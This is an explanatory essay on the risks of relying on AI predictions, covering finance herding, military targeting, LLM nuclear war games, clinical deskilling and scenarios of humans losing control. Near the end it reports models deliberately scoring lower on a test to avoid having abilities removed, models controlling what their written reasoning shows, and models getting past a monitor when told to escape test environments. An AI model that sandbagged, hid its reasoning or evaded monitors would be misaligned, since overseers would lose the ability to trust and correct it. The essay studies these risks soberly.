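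### AI traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI traders behave alike. The researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in this remaining behaviour. The link with capability is based on only seven models, a small sample even though they form 21 pairs.

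When traders act alike, they can make a market more or less accurate, depending on the information they share. In simulated markets, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then used the same false commentary to tell every AI trader that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. With this commentary, pricing errors in markets with only AI traders rose to five to seven times the level in markets with only random traders. Real news is rarely as unanimous or direct as this commentary.

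There is little evidence from outside simulations. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American shares from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same share, they unanimously recommended buying more than 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Zhang reports an error correlation of 0.96, but this mostly restates the agreement, because models that give the same answer must be right or wrong together. The sample also leaves out cases where any model advised holding or gave no call, and DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls.

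Buying from several AI companies may not solve the problem. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five traders from each of three small model families. Adding explanatory text to news of layoffs raised one family's share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, although that family always made up a third of the traders. Counting the models in use would not have revealed this shift. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated AI that manages people's savings and found that using different providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the automatic selling rules less synchronised did. This fits August 2007, when the danger came from funds selling at the same time.

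### What regulators have said

Regulators take the risk seriously but have little data on it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. That October the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, said that heavy use of the same models and hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour (Insurance Journal, 2025).

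The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) also reported "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect markets. This is not very reassuring, because only a few of the 28 responses to the FSB's survey of its members described any data collection on correlated behaviour. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Direct measures, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, did not exist.

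In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and named frontier AI as one of the most pressing emerging risks (InvestmentNews, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, 2026). In October the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). Good practice inside each firm will help with many risks, but only an authority that collects data from all the firms can measure herding, because a bank cannot see what its competitors' models are recommending.

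### The case for a shared model

When institutions share a model, one inspection or repair can benefit all of them. When outsiders tested Epic's sepsis alarm, their results were relevant to hundreds of hospitals, whereas a study of one hospital's doctors reveals little about doctors elsewhere. Pooling records also makes shared errors easier to find, since a mistake that looks like bad luck in one hospital forms a pattern across 100. But a repair helps only the institutions that install it, and many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's alarm long after the second came out.

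Human experts are not independent either. They attend the same schools, read the same news and copy one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents relied more on their own information, and herded less, than financial professionals had on the same task. Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd was most biased on roughly the same topics as the models, though with only five topics this could be chance.

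Whether a monoculture is worth its risks depends partly on whether failures do more harm when they happen together. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with the same rare disease. Independent doctors would each miss it 20% of the time, so about 20 patients would go undiagnosed. A shared model has a 10% chance of being unable to detect the disease, in which case it misses all 100 patients, and otherwise it misses none, so on average it misses 10. A missed diagnosis harms a patient about as much whether or not 99 others are missed too, so the hospitals should use the model. Banks are different, because the financial system can absorb the failure of one bank much more easily than the failure of 100 at once.

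Even in medicine, sharing a model weakens second opinions. Suppose a doctor misses a disease 20% of the time and a model misses it 10% of the time. Two independent doctors would both miss it only 4% of the time, but two hospitals using the same model would both miss it 10% of the time. The best arrangement in this example is to use the model first and then ask a doctor who has not seen its answer. If the doctor's mistakes are independent of the model's, both will miss the disease only 2% of the time.

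## What are the risks of relying on AI predictions in war and international crises?

A hospital can usually wait for a second opinion, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire, and if it shoots down an airliner, nobody can undo the mistake. Armed forces also have few chances to learn whether a prediction was right. They may be unable to visit the site of a strike to find out who was there. If they respond to a predicted attack and none comes, they can't tell whether the response deterred it or the prediction was wrong.

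Unlike tumours on a medical scan, enemies also try to make predictions fail. An army can build decoys, hide launchers among civilian buildings, or behave predictably for months before a surprise attack. A system's accuracy against last month's tactics is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate against next month's.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries defended troops and bases against ballistic missiles. A Patriot's radar tracks an object, its software classifies it, and the battery can then fire with little human involvement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. CNAS (2017), a defence think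 tank, identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The software had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the software mistook a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, it would do so about four times, and four of the 13 objects it labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. Patriot's automation was designed for heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles, the same error rate would have made only four of 1,004 missile labels wrong.

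According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide. They also had little independent evidence to consult. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. MIT Technology Review notes that radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold their fire. But the batteries had little or no contact with those planes. The Army had also trained the operators to trust the software.

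The most practical check was to consider whose aircraft were likely to be over Iraq, which commanders could have done before anyone had to decide in a minute whether to fire. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft there had to be American or British, and that Patriot needed much stricter rules for firing if it could not distinguish aircraft from missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a repaired identification system.

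### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars, which can detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon, picked up nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) tells the story, much of which rests on Petrov's own recollections.

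Petrov was right, but his case does not show that people should generally trust their doubts over a warning system. As with sepsis alarms, the rarer the event, the more likely an alarm is to be false. Suppose the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and would almost certainly detect a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, an alarm raises it to about 1%. If a crisis has already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. If radar that would detect 95% of real attacks then shows nothing by the time missiles should be visible, the chance falls from 50% to about 5%. A second sensor that fails for different reasons is therefore very valuable, provided there is time to wait for it.

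Doubting a computer system had the opposite result in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Friend or foe?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct,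 whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The 16% figure is the least certain because few participants knew that much about AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

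Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they were right in only 53% of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's officer academy, West Point, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the others about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested.

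The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The study counts 516 cases for the cadets, close to the 524 or so easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The experiment is better evidence that trained people can resist bad advice than that they ignore good advice, though it did not test the cadets in combat.

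### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can also advise on whether to escalate a conflict. Researchers cannot check this advice against a correct answer, so they study how models behave in simulated crises.

In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, each control eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that most of the models took violent or nuclear actions on rare occasions.

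Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature. They ran a simplified version with one small model and found that telling it to consider de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%, while making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. But a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice, because a nation that surrendered to every threat would also score low. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals.

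In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
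|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because of these replacements, although its own choices had already been severe. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. No model made a concession, even when losing.

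An opponent can defeat a prediction by changing its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2's actions had repeatedly been milder than its threats. On the final turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. Although Gemini had plenty of evidence for its forecast, all of it came from GPT-5.2's past behaviour.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among five responses to each of 76 crisis scenarios, and found far less nuclear use than Payne did. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in under 2%. Repetition explains some of the gap. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and with a 2% chance on each turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games that long. The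 set-up probably explains most of the rest, since Payne's models were trying to defeat a rival, while Jensen's were answering single questions.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although this gap might partly reflect real differences in military doctrine.

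Few studies compare the models' choices with people's. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of MBA students. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. This shows that the models are poor stand-ins for the students, particularly as a crisis develops, but not that they choose worse, because students are not a standard of good strategy.

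None of these figures measures the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, in which a model would have its own instructions and documents and could propose other options. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more useful finding is that the answers vary considerably with the scenario, the deadline and the wording, so a government that has tested a model in one kind of crisis has learned little about its advice in another.

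### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI extensively in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines satellite images, drone footage, radar data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's Claude through Maven. The allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

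Maven saves a great deal of labour. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites an Army corps that used it to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A military can use that saving to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Suppose a staff working 12-hour shifts has to approve 1,000 targets a day. A staff of 2,000 could spend 24 working hours on each target, while a staff of 20 could spend about 14 minutes. The real figures for Iran are not public, and planners had probably selected many of the targets before the war.

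The rules on verification leave much to commanders' judgment. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers autonomous weapons rather than software that recommends targets to people. A non-binding declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. None of these documents sets a minimum time for review or a maximum error rate.

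On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor writes that several media reports cite US officials who confirmed American involvement, and that the reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot yet say how much AI contributed. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI, but staff with fewer targets to review have more time to discover that a building has become a school.

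### Does faster targeting help?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed matters most against targets that move, such as a missile launcher that may be gone within the hour, and against incoming missiles, which could kill people before a human approves a response. Software could also prevent some human mistakes, as the Vincennes case suggests.

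Critics reply that fast targeting leaves too little time for judgement. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

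There is little evidence on whether AI has made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. It found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. This undermines claims of a proven benefit, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can also change. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't know whether their tools are making things better or worse unless they assess the effects afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

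Even perfectly accurate targeting might not win a war, because a system that predicts whether a building is a missile factory does not predict whether destroying it will make the enemy stop fighting. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

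## Can reliance on AI become impossible to reverse?

Reliance on AI is hard to reverse once people can no longer do the work themselves. An army that has replaced 2,000 targeting staff with 20 people and a computer system cannot go back to the old method on the day the system fails, because it would first have to find and train another 1,980 people. Reliance could become practically impossible to reverse if people also lost the means to notice errors or the power to correct them. The evidence gets weaker at each of these stages. Researchers have measured changes in individual skill, with mixed results. Institutions have lost capacity and measurements, though often for reasons unrelated to AI. The claim that whole societies could lose control this way rests mostly on argument.

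### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so doctors who had become used to it still did many examinations without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done with the AI off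 in the three months after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The doctors may have come to depend on the AI and looked less carefully without it. But this was an observational study, and other things changed too. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

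Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as another possible explanation, since the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. But it would explain a drop at all four centres only if they had all started with an unusually good few months. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex.

Most doctors' rates fell, but five of the 19 accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

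If the AI did make unaided examinations worse, the usual comparison of examinations with and without it overstates its benefit. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, which was 2.9 percentage points more than with it off but no more than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that part of the average 8.1-point benefit reported in earlier randomised trials came from a decline in the comparison group.

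### A follow-up in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of the AI |
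|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after it stopped using the AI differed significantly from its rate before it started. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but adjusting for differences between patients removes nearly all of that gain.

These results contradict the Polish ones less than they appear to. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%,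 nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other evidence is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The worry that routine AI use makes some doctors less careful when it is off is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the effect is permanent.

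### What pilots forget, and what practice costs

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience.

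Lack of practice can be fatal. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. These risks don't justify removing autopilots, which have helped make flying much safer.

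Pilots can practise in a simulator without putting anyone at risk, but doctors practise unaided colonoscopy on real patients. If AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, a clinic that did 1,000 examinations a year without it to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 81 patients who would have had one found with AI. That might be worth it if the AI is likely to fail or if skilled doctors catch what it misses. If neither is true, the clinic should let the skill lapse, as most accountants have with adding long columns of figures quickly in their heads, without harm to their clients.

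### When there is nobody left to take over

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its employees forgets anything. Suppose a laboratory has 100 specialists, 5% of them leave each year, and it does not replace them because AI does the routine work. It has about 60 left after ten years and 36 after 20. If it then starts training more, and training takes six years, the first new specialists will be ready in year 26.

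Losing staff also changes when the laboratory should stop using AI. Suppose that doing the work by hand costs $3 million a year more than using AI. While the laboratory still has its staff, it should go back to the old method if the AI's additional errors cost more than $3 million a year. Once the staff have left, going back would also require spending $20 million on rebuilding, or $2 million a year over ten years, so the laboratory should do it only if the errors cost more than $5 million a year. If the errors cost $4 million a year, it makes sense for the laboratory to keep a system that it would have rejected before the staff left.

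The laboratory can still reverse its decision if it is willing to pay. Reversal becomes impossible only if the old method has disappeared everywhere or the people who want to go back have no say in the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that heavy delegation threatens human influence when people become more dependent on AI systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them.

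### Losing the measurements

Institutions need independent measurements to train a model and to check whether it works, but good predictions can make those measurements look unnecessary. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa* (Yeh et al., 2020) describes a model trained to estimate the wealth of villages from satellite images. In countries it had not been trained on, its estimates explained about 70% of the variation in wealth found by household surveys. A finance ministry might decide to stop paying for surveys as a result, even though they supplied the model's training data and are the only evidence that it works. If the government later subsidised metal roofs, and the model treated metal roofs as a sign of wealth, its estimates would rise even if villagers were no richer, and the ministry would have no new surveys to reveal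 the error.

Governments have cut measurements like these. In February 2025 the United States stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, the source of the wealth data in that study. The next month the US National Weather Service, which was short of staff, suspended weather-balloon launches at two sites and reduced them at six others. AI weather models learn from records based partly on such observations. AI did not cause either cut, but accurate AI predictions would make similar cuts easier to defend.

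A clinic can also keep measuring an AI's accuracy after the measurements have stopped being independent. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have cancer and an AI flags 80 of them. Doctors find 15 of the 20 it missed. The clinic's records then contain 95 cancers, so the AI appears to catch 84% of cases. Some years later, the doctors have become less careful and find only 5 of the 20. The records then contain 85 cancers, and the AI appears to catch 94%. The AI has not improved, and ten more patients have undiagnosed cancer. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so the clinic could discover its mistake years later.

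The Polish decline came to light because the trial kept switching the AI off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose that institutions do this regularly and calculate a "human cognitive drift rate":

$$\text{HCDR}=\frac{Q_H(t_2)-Q_H(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}$$

Here $Q_H(t)$ is how well people perform without AI at time $t$, so a negative rate means they are losing skill. Di Santi and Florida have tried this only in a computer simulation. It is simple enough for institutions to use anyway, but they have to take the first measurement before they adopt the AI, and many have already adopted it without doing so.

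### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how something similar could happen to a whole society. The argument in its first half can be set out in five steps.

1. AI is better at achieving goals that people can easily measure than goals they can't. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.
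2. Companies and governments hand more decisions to such systems because the systems produce better figures.
3. The figures keep improving, but the things they were supposed to represent do not.
4. People respond by choosing better measures and adding rules. Eventually the problem becomes too complicated for them, and they have to delegate that work to AI as well.
5. Human reasoning loses its influence over where society is going, possibly without any moment at which most people agree that something has gone wrong.

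There is good evidence for the first three steps in individual institutions. A hospital algorithm that predicted costs accurately was poor at finding the sickest patients. The problem also occurs without AI. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and a parliamentary committee partly blamed numerical targets. Statisticians were already suspicious because police figures were falling faster than those from a survey that asks households directly about crime. A society would need independent measurements like that survey to escape Christiano's scenario.

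The fourth step has much less support. Researchers found the flaw in the hospital algorithm and showed how to fix it with ordinary statistics. More powerful systems may have flaws that are harder to understand, but people may also have better tools for finding them.

The fifth step is hard to test because, if Christiano is right, people may not notice it happening, but their failure to notice would not be evidence for his argument. A better test would be to compare the figures that institutions try to improve with independent measures of the same things. If the two diverged in many fields and attempts to close the gap kept failing, that would support him.

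### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) also describes how people could lose control without any hostile AI, but gives a different reason. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, they lose that leverage.

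| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work and cooperation | Some historical evidence, but disputed |
| AI replaces people because each organisation gains by using it | Good for some tasks |
| Institutions that need people less pay less attention to them | Indirect and disputed |
| Losing influence in one area, such as the economy, weakens it in others, such as politics | Plausible, but hard to measure |
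| People cannot get their influence back | None yet |

The closest historical comparison is with countries that get much of their revenue from oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments attend closely to their interests because they vote, which is another reason to doubt that governments neglect people they don't depend on economically. This is less reassuring if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, AI weakens formal controls such as voting as well as the leverage that people get from being needed.

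*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption could fail because building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and functioning courts, which a society with worsening institutions might struggle to maintain. However, Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI.

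Their argument does not depend on overtrust. Even if every institution tested its AI carefully and relied on it exactly as much as the results justified, people could still lose influence through the combined effect of those decisions. Better testing would therefore help much more with the problem Christiano describes than with theirs.

### An adviser with a slant

People who can no longer check an adviser's forecasts have to hope that the adviser is honest. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster could become biased because its maker is biased, because a government requires it to favour certain conclusions, or because its training text introduces a bias by accident. Accidental bias already exists, since three older models all overestimated how often events would happen. Deliberate bias can work too, as the chatbot that promoted a worse index fund showed.

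An AI's own aims could also slant its forecasts. In the second half of his essay, Christiano argues that training might produce systems that seek influence, because a system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well in training. Some evidence suggests that models can misrepresent their abilities. In 2024 the company Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test together with a document implying that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some of the models then scored lower than they otherwise did. The test was artificial, and deliberately failing at arithmetic is very different from slanting forecasts for years to gain power.

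Even a damaging slant in an AI adviser's forecasts could be very hard to detect. Suppose a regulator blocks any product with more than a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. For one kind of product the true chance is 12%, but the adviser's forecast is 8%, so the regulator approves every product of that kind. The slant worsens the adviser's expected Brier score on these products by only 0.0016, the square of the 0.04 error. If they make up 25 of its 1,000 forecasts each year, its overall score worsens by 0.00004.

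The regulator could look at these products separately. After ten years it would have approved 250, with 20 predicted accidents and about 30 actual ones. Chance alone often moves such a total by four or five, so a decade of records would be barely enough to reveal the problem. The regulator would also need to suspect already that the predictions on this subject were slanted, because anyone who searches hundreds of subjects will find a few with gaps this large by chance.

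Forecasts about the distant future have no track record to check, so people may try to judge an AI adviser by its reasoning. That is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling, when asked to, what their written reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weakly secured test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. These results mean that an adviser's plausible explanation is weak evidence of its honesty, though they don't show that models hide their reasoning for purposes of their own, because the models tested were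 following instructions.

Asking a second AI helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Astral Codex Ten suggests letting AI forecasters bet against one another in prediction markets, where a biased forecaster would lose money to an unbiased one. This works well for questions that resolve soon but poorly for a forecast about 2060, because few people want to tie up their money for decades. Prediction markets also can't settle what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

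### Is there time to correct mistakes?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubt that AI will far surpass human forecasters, give the best-developed reply to these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations are slow to adopt even very capable technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change their procedures, training and rules. Businesses also have little reason to use AI that they can't control, since it would make too many costly errors. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures, instead of trying to prevent one predicted catastrophe.

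Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, which is a good reason to doubt that human influence will vanish within a few years. But an institution's caution depends on who bears the harm from errors, as the contrast between Zillow and Robodebt showed. Resilience also depends on trained staff, alternative methods and independent measurements, which institutions may stop funding when a system seems reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation is sound, but institutions would have to follow it before a system fails.

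Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, is more optimistic. He expects AI to disrupt work and possibly threaten human survival, and argues that society is more likely to get through this if it has very good advice about where different policies lead. If so, refusing to rely on AI forecasts could be more dangerous than relying on them too much. He is less hopeful that people will listen, because they already ignore AI systems that could correct their false beliefs, but he thinks a series of accurate forecasts over many years might gradually persuade them.

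His argument and Christiano's can both be right. Accurate forecasts could help a government see that it is losing control, as long as it still collects the data to check them and employs people who can act on the warning. But an AI adviser would earn public trust mostly through its record on short-range questions, while the transition depends on long-range and unprecedented ones.

### How 272 experts rated overreliance

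In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks. They ran the survey from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity but eighth by the number of experts who named it a top-three concern. Experts rated health care highly vulnerable to it, with a median score of 4 out of 5. The category is broader than overtrust in predictions, since it includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

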